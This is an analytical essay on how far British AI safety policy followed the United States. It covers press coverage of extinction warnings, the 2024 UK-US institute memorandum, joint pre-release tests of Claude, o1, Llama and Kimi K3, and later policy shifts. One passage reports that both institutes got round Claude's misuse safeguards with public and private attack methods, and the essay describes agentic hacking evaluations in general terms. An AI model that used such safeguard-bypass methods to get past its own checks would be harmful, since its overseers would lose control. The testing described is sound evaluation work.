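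This is the clearest case of a British minister quoting an American text. It is weaker evidence that the text changed his policy, because the Downing Street statement on "existential threats" came first. Sunak found the American text useful because it was a short sentence, signed by well-known people, that suited a position he had already begun to take.

The American government had access to the same texts and to more of their authors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reports that the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier. It describes a change of tone in a new federal research plan, which called for more work on "existential risk". That was still a much smaller step than making extreme risk the subject of a world summit, as Britain did. If reading American warnings had been enough to move a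 government, the American government would probably have gone at least as far as the British one.

### What counts of news coverage can show

A study by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, supports the suspicion that companies shape news coverage of AI. In 2018, before ChatGPT, the institute examined eight months of articles about AI in six British outlets. Nearly 60% concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Industry sources could include DeepMind in London as well as Google in California, so the figures are clearer evidence of reliance on companies than of reliance on America.

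Coverage grew more alarming after ChatGPT's release. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines for the point that alarmist coverage often matches existential-risk themes. Evidence from British headlines alone cannot show where the alarm came from. Measuring how stories moved between the two countries would require dated samples from both and a record of which outlet ran each story first and which later reports cited or reprinted it.

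After the summit, Oliver Marsh of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch wrote in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that reporting in Britain and abroad "largely repeated the frontier risks emphasis", because catastrophe appeals to journalists. He thought even critical articles tended to assume that the technology was unstoppable. Marsh did not count articles, so this is an informed critic's impression. But he saw the same pattern in several countries, which is evidence against a purely British or American explanation.

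The press also published plenty of scepticism. In June 2023 the London journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a week later the *Washington Post* published a dismissive article about students at Stanford and other elite universities who feared an AI apocalypse. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it would not rule out catastrophe.

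A British minister in 2023 could therefore read both the warning and the rebuttal in English, often in the same week. This explains how Sunak could know both arguments so quickly, but it doesn't explain why he acted on one of them.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the complaint by Aitken and others that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, another read about immediate risks, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not differ between the groups.

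Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about existential risk made catastrophe seem more plausible. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 could easily have been due to chance.

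If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, as critics fear, ratings of those harms should fall. The table shows how the ratings changed. The last column gives p-values, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
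|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 (US) | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 (US) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 (US) | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 (US and UK) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 (US) | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 (US and UK) | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 (US) | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. This gives little support to the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third study thought immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them.

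The single fall was not quite statistically significant, and it came from the only study with British participants. Britons made up half of that study but only 1,500 of the 10,800 participants overall. The third study did not reproduce the fall, but all its participants were American. The article's main text does not report British and American results separately, so its conclusion is much better supported for the United States than for Britain.

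The experiments also measured people's reactions to five headlines in one sitting. Months of front pages might work differently.

### What the public thought

Extinction may be a poor subject for rousing the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built around it have not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and see nothing about their own lives in the story. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they favoured those about more immediate harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. When Sunak talked about extinction, he was not choosing the theme most likely to interest voters.

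The press release for the extinction statement quoted a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Ipsos's AI Monitor, which asks the same questions in about 30 countries, has found people in English-speaking countries more nervous than most about products and services that use AI. This fits the idea that a shared press spread a shared mood, but someone can be nervous about a bank's chatbot without thinking about extinction. People were also nervous in English-speaking countries whose governments did much less than Britain's on AI safety in 2023.

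### Canada, Australia and the European Parliament

Canada is the best comparison with Britain. The Senate of Canada's *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that a senator read the extinction statement to the minister of public safety on 31 May 2023, a day after it came out. The warning reached Canadian politics about as fast as it reached Downing Street. Canada also had closer ties to the scientists, since Hinton lived in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal. But it did not host a summit in 2023, and it launched its AI safety institute only in November 2024.

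Australians could read the same stories, and the Spectator's Australian edition carried the magazine's article on Sunak's speech. Their government announced an AI safety institute in late 2025, two years after Britain's. People in Ireland and New Zealand could also read the British and American press, and neither country founded an institute in 2023.

Britain differs from these countries in more than its prime minister. It has DeepMind, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and large intelligence agencies, and it wanted a new international role after leaving the European Union. The comparison therefore shows that the shared press was not enough to produce the summit, though it may still have contributed. The explanation must also include something Britain had and Canada lacked.

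A shared language was not necessary for the warning to spread, either. According to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk from AI was also discussed from the president's lectern in the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. The pause letter was available in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese. English is the working language of AI research almost everywhere, and politicians in Brussels had little trouble following a one-sentence statement. European politicians heard the same warning, but the European Union kept working on a different kind of policy, a law organised mainly around how people use AI.

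### How ministers differ from the public

An experiment on newspaper readers, however well designed, cannot establish what happened in Downing Street. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes this limit in Hoes and Gilardi's results, which count against the idea that individuals are distracted but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A survey participant can give high scores to both extinction and discrimination, but a prime minister planning a two-day summit has to choose its subject and guest list, and whatever he includes takes time from something else. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can make well-documented harms less visible in this way.

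Ministers also had sources of information that newspaper readers lacked. Looking back in the Institute for Government's *Paul Scully*, Scully called Sunak "a tech guy" with a real interest in the subject, who "grabbed the AI safety summit" and led it himself. Scully did not mention newspapers or public pressure. He recalled that Sunak dealt directly with the largest technology companies, which sometimes frustrated the minister responsible for the smaller ones. Scully may be flattering his old boss, but his account fits what happened in May, when Sunak's position changed before his AI minister's written answers did.

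Parliament took up the subject later still. Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate* covers a Commons debate on 29 June that the MP who moved it described as the first general debate on AI. The MP welcomed the summit Sunak had announced three weeks earlier as a chance to build a "silicon bridge" to the technology. The MP also praised OpenAI's decision, announced the day before the debate, to open an office in London.

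ChatGPT, a possible common cause of the two governments' policies, may also explain much of the press coverage. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT brought interest and money to AI, and that fears about faster development followed. It treats this as a simpler explanation than the claim that talk of extinction created the excitement and investment. After the summit, Clifford similarly told a House of Commons committee that extraordinary investment had made both the public and policymakers interested. If so, the alarming headlines and the new policy would have appeared together even if the press had not influenced ministers.

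By 2026 American warnings were reaching Parliament with help from organised campaigners. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 29 January in which Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for its support. That week Dario Amodei had published an essay saying that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* shows that a speaker in the debate quoted the essay and then turned immediately to a report by Britain's own AI Security Institute, which did not exist in the spring of 2023.

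## The 2024 memorandum and the joint work of the two institutes

The memorandum that Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan signed on 1 April 2024 listed what the two institutes planned to do together, so we can check how much of it they did. To test a model together, they needed common software, methods they both trusted and access to the model. Reports on joint tests usually name the tools used, which helps show whose methods the institutes followed.

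### The text of the memorandum

The UK government published a summary of the memorandum's "key elements", so the full text may contain terms that outsiders haven't seen. The central aim in the summary is an "interoperable programme of work", meaning that each institute could use the other's tests and findings without starting again.

To that end, the institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and procedures, and to perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intend to collaborate on technical research, to "explore" exchanges of personnel, and to share information as far as laws and contracts allow. The two governments also hope to set up similar partnerships with other countries and to work with them on international standards for testing.

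Some of these clauses are much easier to fulfil than others. The joint test is the only item with a number, so anyone can check it. A single meeting might count as exploring personnel exchanges. The information clause excludes anything that contracts forbid the institutes to share, which could be a lot, since AI companies supply the unreleased models and can set conditions. The summary has no deadlines, budget or complaints procedure.

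The memorandum is not legally binding, so the main check was political. Donelan repeated the list of five activities in a written statement to MPs, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), and MPs could later ask ministers what had become of them.

Officials promised more in their publicity. The US Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, mentions "expert personnel exchanges" in a subheading, but the text below refers only to "exploring" them. AISI said the two institutes would "share model access", which the published summary doesn't mention.

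According to the summary, the two governments wanted to cooperate "with a view to increasing alignment over time", and they meant their joint research to help bring their policies closer too. Similarity was therefore an official goal of both governments from April 2024, and nothing in the summary puts either one in charge. If their testing methods grew more alike after that date, the memorandum is an obvious reason, and the similarity is poor evidence about where British policy came from in 2023.

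### Two tests before release

The institutes first tested an unreleased model together in the autumn of 2024, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October. They next tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, and their scores are of little use for judging the dangers of AI now, but the reports on these tests remain the most detailed public account of how the institutes worked together.

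NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except safeguards. The institutes only asked the models questions in some tests, and in others set them up as agents that could also take actions.

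The technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes how the agents worked. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with its reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps.

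Before the main test, staff ran the agents on a practice set of tasks, read the results and fixed any prompts or settings that had held the model back. Real users have months to learn how to use a model well, so testers who stopped at a poor first attempt would underestimate what it can do.

The table gives the main scores. The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early version of o1). They compared o1 with all four of these models.

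| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | American | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks | British | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | American | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | British | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | British | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

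An "apprentice" in the British tests is someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The machine-learning score is an average, where 0% means the agent made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best improvement by humans.

Only the American institute published results in biology. It tested Claude on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared its scores with those of a group of PhD-level scientists. Without extra tools, Claude did significantly worse than the scientists in every category except reading tables. With access to specialist software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute said it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and it used the same words about o1 a month later.

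Both institutes tested Claude's safeguards, the Americans with publicly known methods of attack and the British with a mixture of public and private ones. Both got round the safeguards in the version they tested, as researchers had already done with other companies' models. NIST pointed out that the United States and Britain differ on what counts as a harmful request. A shared approach to testing safeguards would therefore need some agreement about what the model ought to refuse.

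### How reliable the scores were

For the hacking challenges, the American institute counted a success if the model solved a challenge at least once in ten attempts. This is a sensible measure when an attacker can easily see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. If the model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

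1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that the model succeeded in 34.5% of single attempts and solved 45% of the challenges within ten attempts. The number of attempts matters because a 10% chance of success per attempt becomes about 65% over ten independent attempts.

The o1 model solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). With so few challenges, each percentage has a standard error of about eight points, so judging by the scores alone, the difference could easily be luck. But o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did, which is better evidence that it was somewhat more capable. Claude solved 13 (32.5%), one fewer than the best model it was compared with.

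The two reports also allow a rough check of consistency, though neither institute drew attention to it. The December report used the same four models for comparison that the institutes had tested in November, so the best score among them should have stayed about the same. It stayed at 35% on the American hacking challenges and went from 66% to 67% in software engineering. But it rose from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice tasks and from 47% to 58% in general reasoning, and fell from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning test.

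Several things could explain this. The November report used a pre-release version of Claude, the institutes may have adjusted their agents, and they may not have run every comparison model on every test. There were also only 13 British tasks at apprentice level, so one extra success could add nearly eight percentage points. Whatever the cause, some of the tests gave unstable results from one month to the next, which makes it harder for another government to rely on them.

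The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Both institutes adapted their agents to help the model recover from mistakes, and they warned that a version with better tool use might score higher.

### How joint the joint tests were

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and called the work "parallel" testing. That seems fair, since NIST itself called the tests "separate but complementary" and every score in the table comes from one institute or the other. The British institute used 32 hacking tasks it had developed privately and 15 from a public competition, while the American institute used 40 challenges from four other competitions.

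Running different tests let the institutes examine more in the short time they had with each model. Two teams with different methods are also less likely to overlook the same thing. But the published results don't show whether the two institutes would have given the same model the same score.

The institutes did not jointly decide whether a model was safe. In both technical reports, they warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They gave each company their findings before it released its model, but published the Claude results four weeks after the release and the o1 results 13 days after. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out the results.

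### The promised test on a public model

In October and November 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They ran the test for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that was about to hold its first meeting in San Francisco. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise without mentioning the memorandum, but the exercise clearly meets the clause's terms for a joint test on a publicly accessible model.

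The institutes wanted to learn how to test a model together, so it didn't matter much that the questions were easy and had nothing to do with weapons. One set was mathematics problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet the scores they recorded differed by more than five percentage points.

Technical staff from the three countries met every week and shared their code and records to find out why their scores differed. Their software allowed the model different amounts of text before cutting it off, and picked the final answer out of that text in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. A government relying on the first Singaporean figure would have thought the model made mistakes about three times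 as often as it did.

A reading test produced a wider gap, this time partly by design. The institutes measured answers with an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what the model answered was right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The American institute asked the model to reason in steps and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7%. The British institute gave basic instructions and got 73.3%, while Singapore got 77.5%. None of these figures is wrong, but the Americans came closer to measuring what the model could do with skilled help, and the British to measuring what it did for someone who just asked. The exercise showed, at very little risk, that the institutes would have to agree on which of these they wanted to measure before they could share an approach to evaluation.

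### Staff, information and research

A November 2026 copy of AISI's list of posts records no exchange of staff with the American institute. An exchange, particularly a short one, could have taken place without an announcement. But AISI publicises much smaller things, including new software tools and conference appearances, so it would probably have announced a successful exchange programme. Paul Christiano's move from advising the British taskforce to working for the American institute doesn't count, because he changed jobs before the memorandum could have had any effect.

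UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, announced an office in San Francisco. The office put British officials close to the AI companies, on the other side of the country from the Commerce Department.

The clause on sharing information is the hardest to check, because the institutes may share information without leaving a public record. They say they worked together on methods and on interpreting their findings, and they exchanged code and records in the Llama exercise. It is unknown whether the British shared their unpublished biology results with the Americans.

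Joint research continued after the change of government in Washington. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after the two institutes examined their systems. NIST said the American institute had completed its part "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", and UK AISI also presented the collaborations as work with both governments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company worked with them under voluntary agreements. The institutes' research led to changes in the companies' products. Neither of the 2024 reports claims such a result.

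### Joint tests since 2024

The o1 report of December 2024 covers the last joint test of an unreleased model on AISI's list, though the institutes may have carried out others in private. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Most of the British institute's 2026 evaluations of new American models appeared under its name alone.

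The two institutes published another joint report on 23 July 2026, this time on a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and a few days before the model was due to become available for download. Unlike the 2024 reports, it presents the results as joint work, without specifying which institute ran which tests.

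One of the tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the leading downloadable model. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models had completed it in six or seven out of ten.

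The other test has 41 tasks about exploiting weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the target machine, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

The institutes listed several reasons for caution. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so ordinary users would have faced restrictions that the testers did not. They could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how its developer hosted it.

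This joint report looks more American in its framing than the 2024 tests. One chart uses the American institute's categories, comparing the best models from the United States with the best from "the PRC" over time, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* attributes that analysis to the American institute. The Americans had already assessed an earlier Kimi model on their own and described it as a sign of the growing depth of China's AI sector. The British institute found in its own study that July that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the leaders, but it presented the comparison as one between open models, which people can download, and closed ones.

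### Whose methods and tools?

The British institute started testing first. In February 2024 it reported that it had begun testing models before their release. The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, when NIST said it would give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with the British institute.

In April 2024, the British institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, free for anyone to use. The American institute then rebuilt its set of 40 hacking challenges to work with agents based on Inspect. The three institutes also used Inspect in the Llama exercise, alongside a platform called Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name).

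The American institute used British ideas as well as the software. The British institute had divided hacking into nine areas, such as finding weaknesses, exploiting them and deceiving people, and rated the difficulty of each task on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. In a footnote to the o1 report, the American institute said which areas of "the UK's taxonomy" its own challenges tested. The 32-step attack in the Kimi K3 report is probably British as well, since the British institute had built two simulations of that kind and reported results from them earlier in 2026.

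But most of the questions came from the United States. Researchers at Stanford had assembled the hacking challenges that the American institute used, and the test about the Chrome browser came from Carnegie Mellon University. Even the British institute took its 15 public tasks from CSAW, a competition run by New York University. In the published tests, the British often supplied the software and the way of classifying tasks.

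In testing, the best-documented borrowing was by the United States from Britain, which is a real difficulty for the view that Britain simply imported its approach from the American government. Araujo, Fort and Guest go further in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), saying that people typically credit Britain with the idea of an AI safety institute. In their view, the process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes.

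The use of British tools doesn't mean that Washington took its policy from Britain. Inspect was free, and a small team in a hurry would have had good reason to use it whatever it thought of British policy. Many of the British institute's senior staff had also come from American companies, so some of the expertise behind its methods may have been American. The use of these tools is good evidence that Britain was an equal partner in technical work, but weaker evidence about why either government first became worried.

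### Budgets, staff and powers

Britain could supply tools partly because it spent much more. The 2024 figures come from Araujo and colleagues, except for the British staff number, which comes from the institute itself. The 2026 budgets come from an opinion article in Mint and are less certain.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in 2024 | £100 million until 2030 | $10 million for 2024/25 |
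| Budget in 2026 | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Staff in 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers | About a dozen |
| Main work in 2024 | Evaluations, research, international coordination | Evaluations, developing and setting standards |
| Main work in 2026 | Evaluations and research on security risks | Security testing, standards, contact with industry |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

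At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, more than eight times the American budget. The *Mint* article also says the British institute received £240 million in 2025. That is about three and a half years of its £66 million annual budget, so the two figures may describe the same money and shouldn't be added together.

The American institute has more resources than its budget shows, because it can call on experts elsewhere in government. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped it test o1's hacking abilities, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. By 2026 its agreements with companies also allowed evaluators from across the government to take part in testing in classified settings. The British institute can also turn to security agencies, but it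 hired far more researchers of its own.

The two institutes had somewhat different purposes from the start. The American one belongs to a standards agency and was meant to help write guidelines for industry, while the British one concentrated on research. Under the Trump administration, the American institute also became industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that these built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced separate agreements with the two institutes on the same day.

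Araujo and colleagues treat the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the first institutes, in contrast to the European Union's AI Office, which also evaluates models but enforces a law. Neither Britain nor the United States gave its institute such powers, a similarity that is easy to overlook because it involves no action by either government.

The American institute has also been much less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and an official from elsewhere in the Commerce Department took over temporarily, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. But the technical staff evidently carried on without him, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out three days after the news of his resignation. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three of the institute's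 senior officials to the White House. By 8 November the institute still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which called it "tiny". If it has stopped publishing entirely, outsiders will find it much harder to know whether the memorandum still leads to any joint work.

### Canada, Australia and the international network

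On 29 February 2024, a month before Britain signed the American memorandum, the British institute announced a similar partnership with Inria, France's national institute for computer science. A partnership with Canada followed in May 2024, one with Australia in May 2026, and a joint statement with Germany in June 2026.

The Australian agreement is a memorandum between the British and Australian institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes plans to share research and information about what frontier models can do, and to develop good practice in testing. The agreement would also "open the door" to staff exchanges. These terms are close to those of the American memorandum, except that the press release includes no promise of a joint test.

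Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026. The text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, commits them to work on compatible security standards and regularly discuss new capabilities and risks. They will also be "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". British officials were therefore still only exploring exchanges two and a half years after the American memorandum, and with Canada they were only exploring joint tests too.

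Under the Canadian text, Britain and Canada will pass sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", a provision missing from the published American summary. The Five Eyes are Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence since the early Cold War. Britain and Canada also note that the alliance's cybersecurity partners jointly urged organisations in June 2026 to act on the risks of AI-assisted attacks.

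This intelligence alliance seems to matter to British AI safety policy mainly as a secure way to send information between governments that had other reasons to cooperate. Three of Britain's partners belong to it, and trust built up over decades must make it easier to discuss a model that can break into computer networks. But Britain's partners also include France and Germany, which are not members, and France came first. New Zealand is a member, but AISI lists no agreement with it.

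The two institutes also belong to a wider international network. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar: Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union. The American government arranged the network's first meeting, in November 2024, so the United States sometimes took the lead in diplomacy. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026.

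AISI has tested unreleased models jointly with the American institute, but its list shows no such test with Canada, Australia, France or Germany. This probably has more to do with where the companies are than with intelligence ties. A French or Australian institute could offer Britain good researchers, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco.

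## British policy after Washington changed course

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden on 20 January 2025 and began undoing Biden's AI policy the same day. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether Britain follows American policy. If it does, British policy should soon have changed in the same direction.

British policy after Washington changed course is a messy test of American influence, because other things changed too. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, six months before Trump took office, and Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. AI also improved. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the British institute at first found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, which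 is more than fivefold a year. If ministers worried more in 2026 than in 2024, these results alone may explain it.

Canada and Australia, also US allies, offer a rough comparison because they dealt with the same president and the same AI models. Where Britain moved with Washington and they did not, the explanation must include something about Britain.

### What changed in Washington

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, which ended the requirement that the largest developers report to the government. Three days later, he signed a new order telling officials to review what they had done under Biden's and drop anything that hindered American dominance in AI.

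The American institute survived, but in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a new name for it that left out the word "safety". He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He kept the institute testing for hacking, biological and chemical risks. He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which could easily have included a British law on frontier models. A second renaming, in the autumn of 2026, replaced "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

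American testing therefore changed less than American vocabulary did. Law and diplomacy changed more sharply. In September 2026 a White House official said the United States would ask the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, not to create any new bodies to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Lutnick co-hosted the meeting, which opened that day in North Carolina, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

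Later that month Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", a post quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump was evidently willing to let outsiders check AI companies as long as the companies agreed and no international body was in charge.

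Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that the Trump administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI while it was still dealing with divisions at home. Because of those divisions, a British official who wanted to follow Washington in 2026 would have had some trouble working out where US policy was heading.

### Paris and the new name

The best evidence that Britain followed the new administration comes from one week in February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned them against paralysing the technology with regulation. About 60 countries signed the summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain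 declined to sign.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more about national security. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris.

Britain's stated reason for not signing has some basis. The Paris statement dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and jobs, and barely covered the severe dangers that the Bletchley summit was held to address. A government that cared about those dangers had grounds to be disappointed. If both governments meant what they said, they refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons, since Vance was worried about too much regulation and the British about too little substance.

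But Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan had all supported the Bletchley Declaration or its successors, and all four signed in Paris. Governments disappointed by a weak declaration usually sign it and complain. An anonymous Labour MP told the *Guardian* that Britain had little strategic room to do anything except follow the United States, and that American companies might stop working with the British institute if Britain looked too restrictive. This is only one person's opinion, but the motive is plausible, and it involves the companies as much as the White House. The British complaints were probably real, and the wish to avoid a quarrel with a new president probably made it easier to act on them.

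Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He also announced a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

Kyle cannot have copied the American institute's new name, because the Americans didn't adopt it until nearly four months later. He could have been responding to Vance's speech three days earlier, but that is a short time to rename a government body, and officials had probably been preparing the change before the speech. They had also known since November that Trump was coming back. Britain gave up almost nothing by changing the name, and the change may have protected the institute's relations with an administration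 that disliked the old one.

### The frontier AI bill

Before the American election, the Labour Party promised to go further than Biden had. Its June 2024 manifesto proposed binding regulation for the handful of companies that make the most powerful models. Congress had passed no such law. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year to turn the companies' voluntary agreements with the government into legal duties.

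In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had meant to publish an AI bill before Christmas but had delayed it as they sought to align with the Trump administration. By December 2026 the government had still not set a timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Some of Britain's reluctance to legislate on AI predates Trump's return to office, so it can't all be explained by Britain following Washington. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's programme for Parliament, said only that ministers would "seek to establish" suitable legislation, and listed no AI bill. Within weeks of winning power, Labour asked Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, to review how AI could help the economy grow. Ministers published the resulting AI Opportunities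 Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026), who are critical of Labour's approach, take the choice of Clifford as a sign of more continuity than change. They also recall Kyle's advice, in late 2024, that the government should show "a sense of humility" towards the largest technology companies, and warn that humility could become deference.

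Ministers later gave a different reason for having no bill. At the Labour conference in the autumn of 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain lacks the power stations and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

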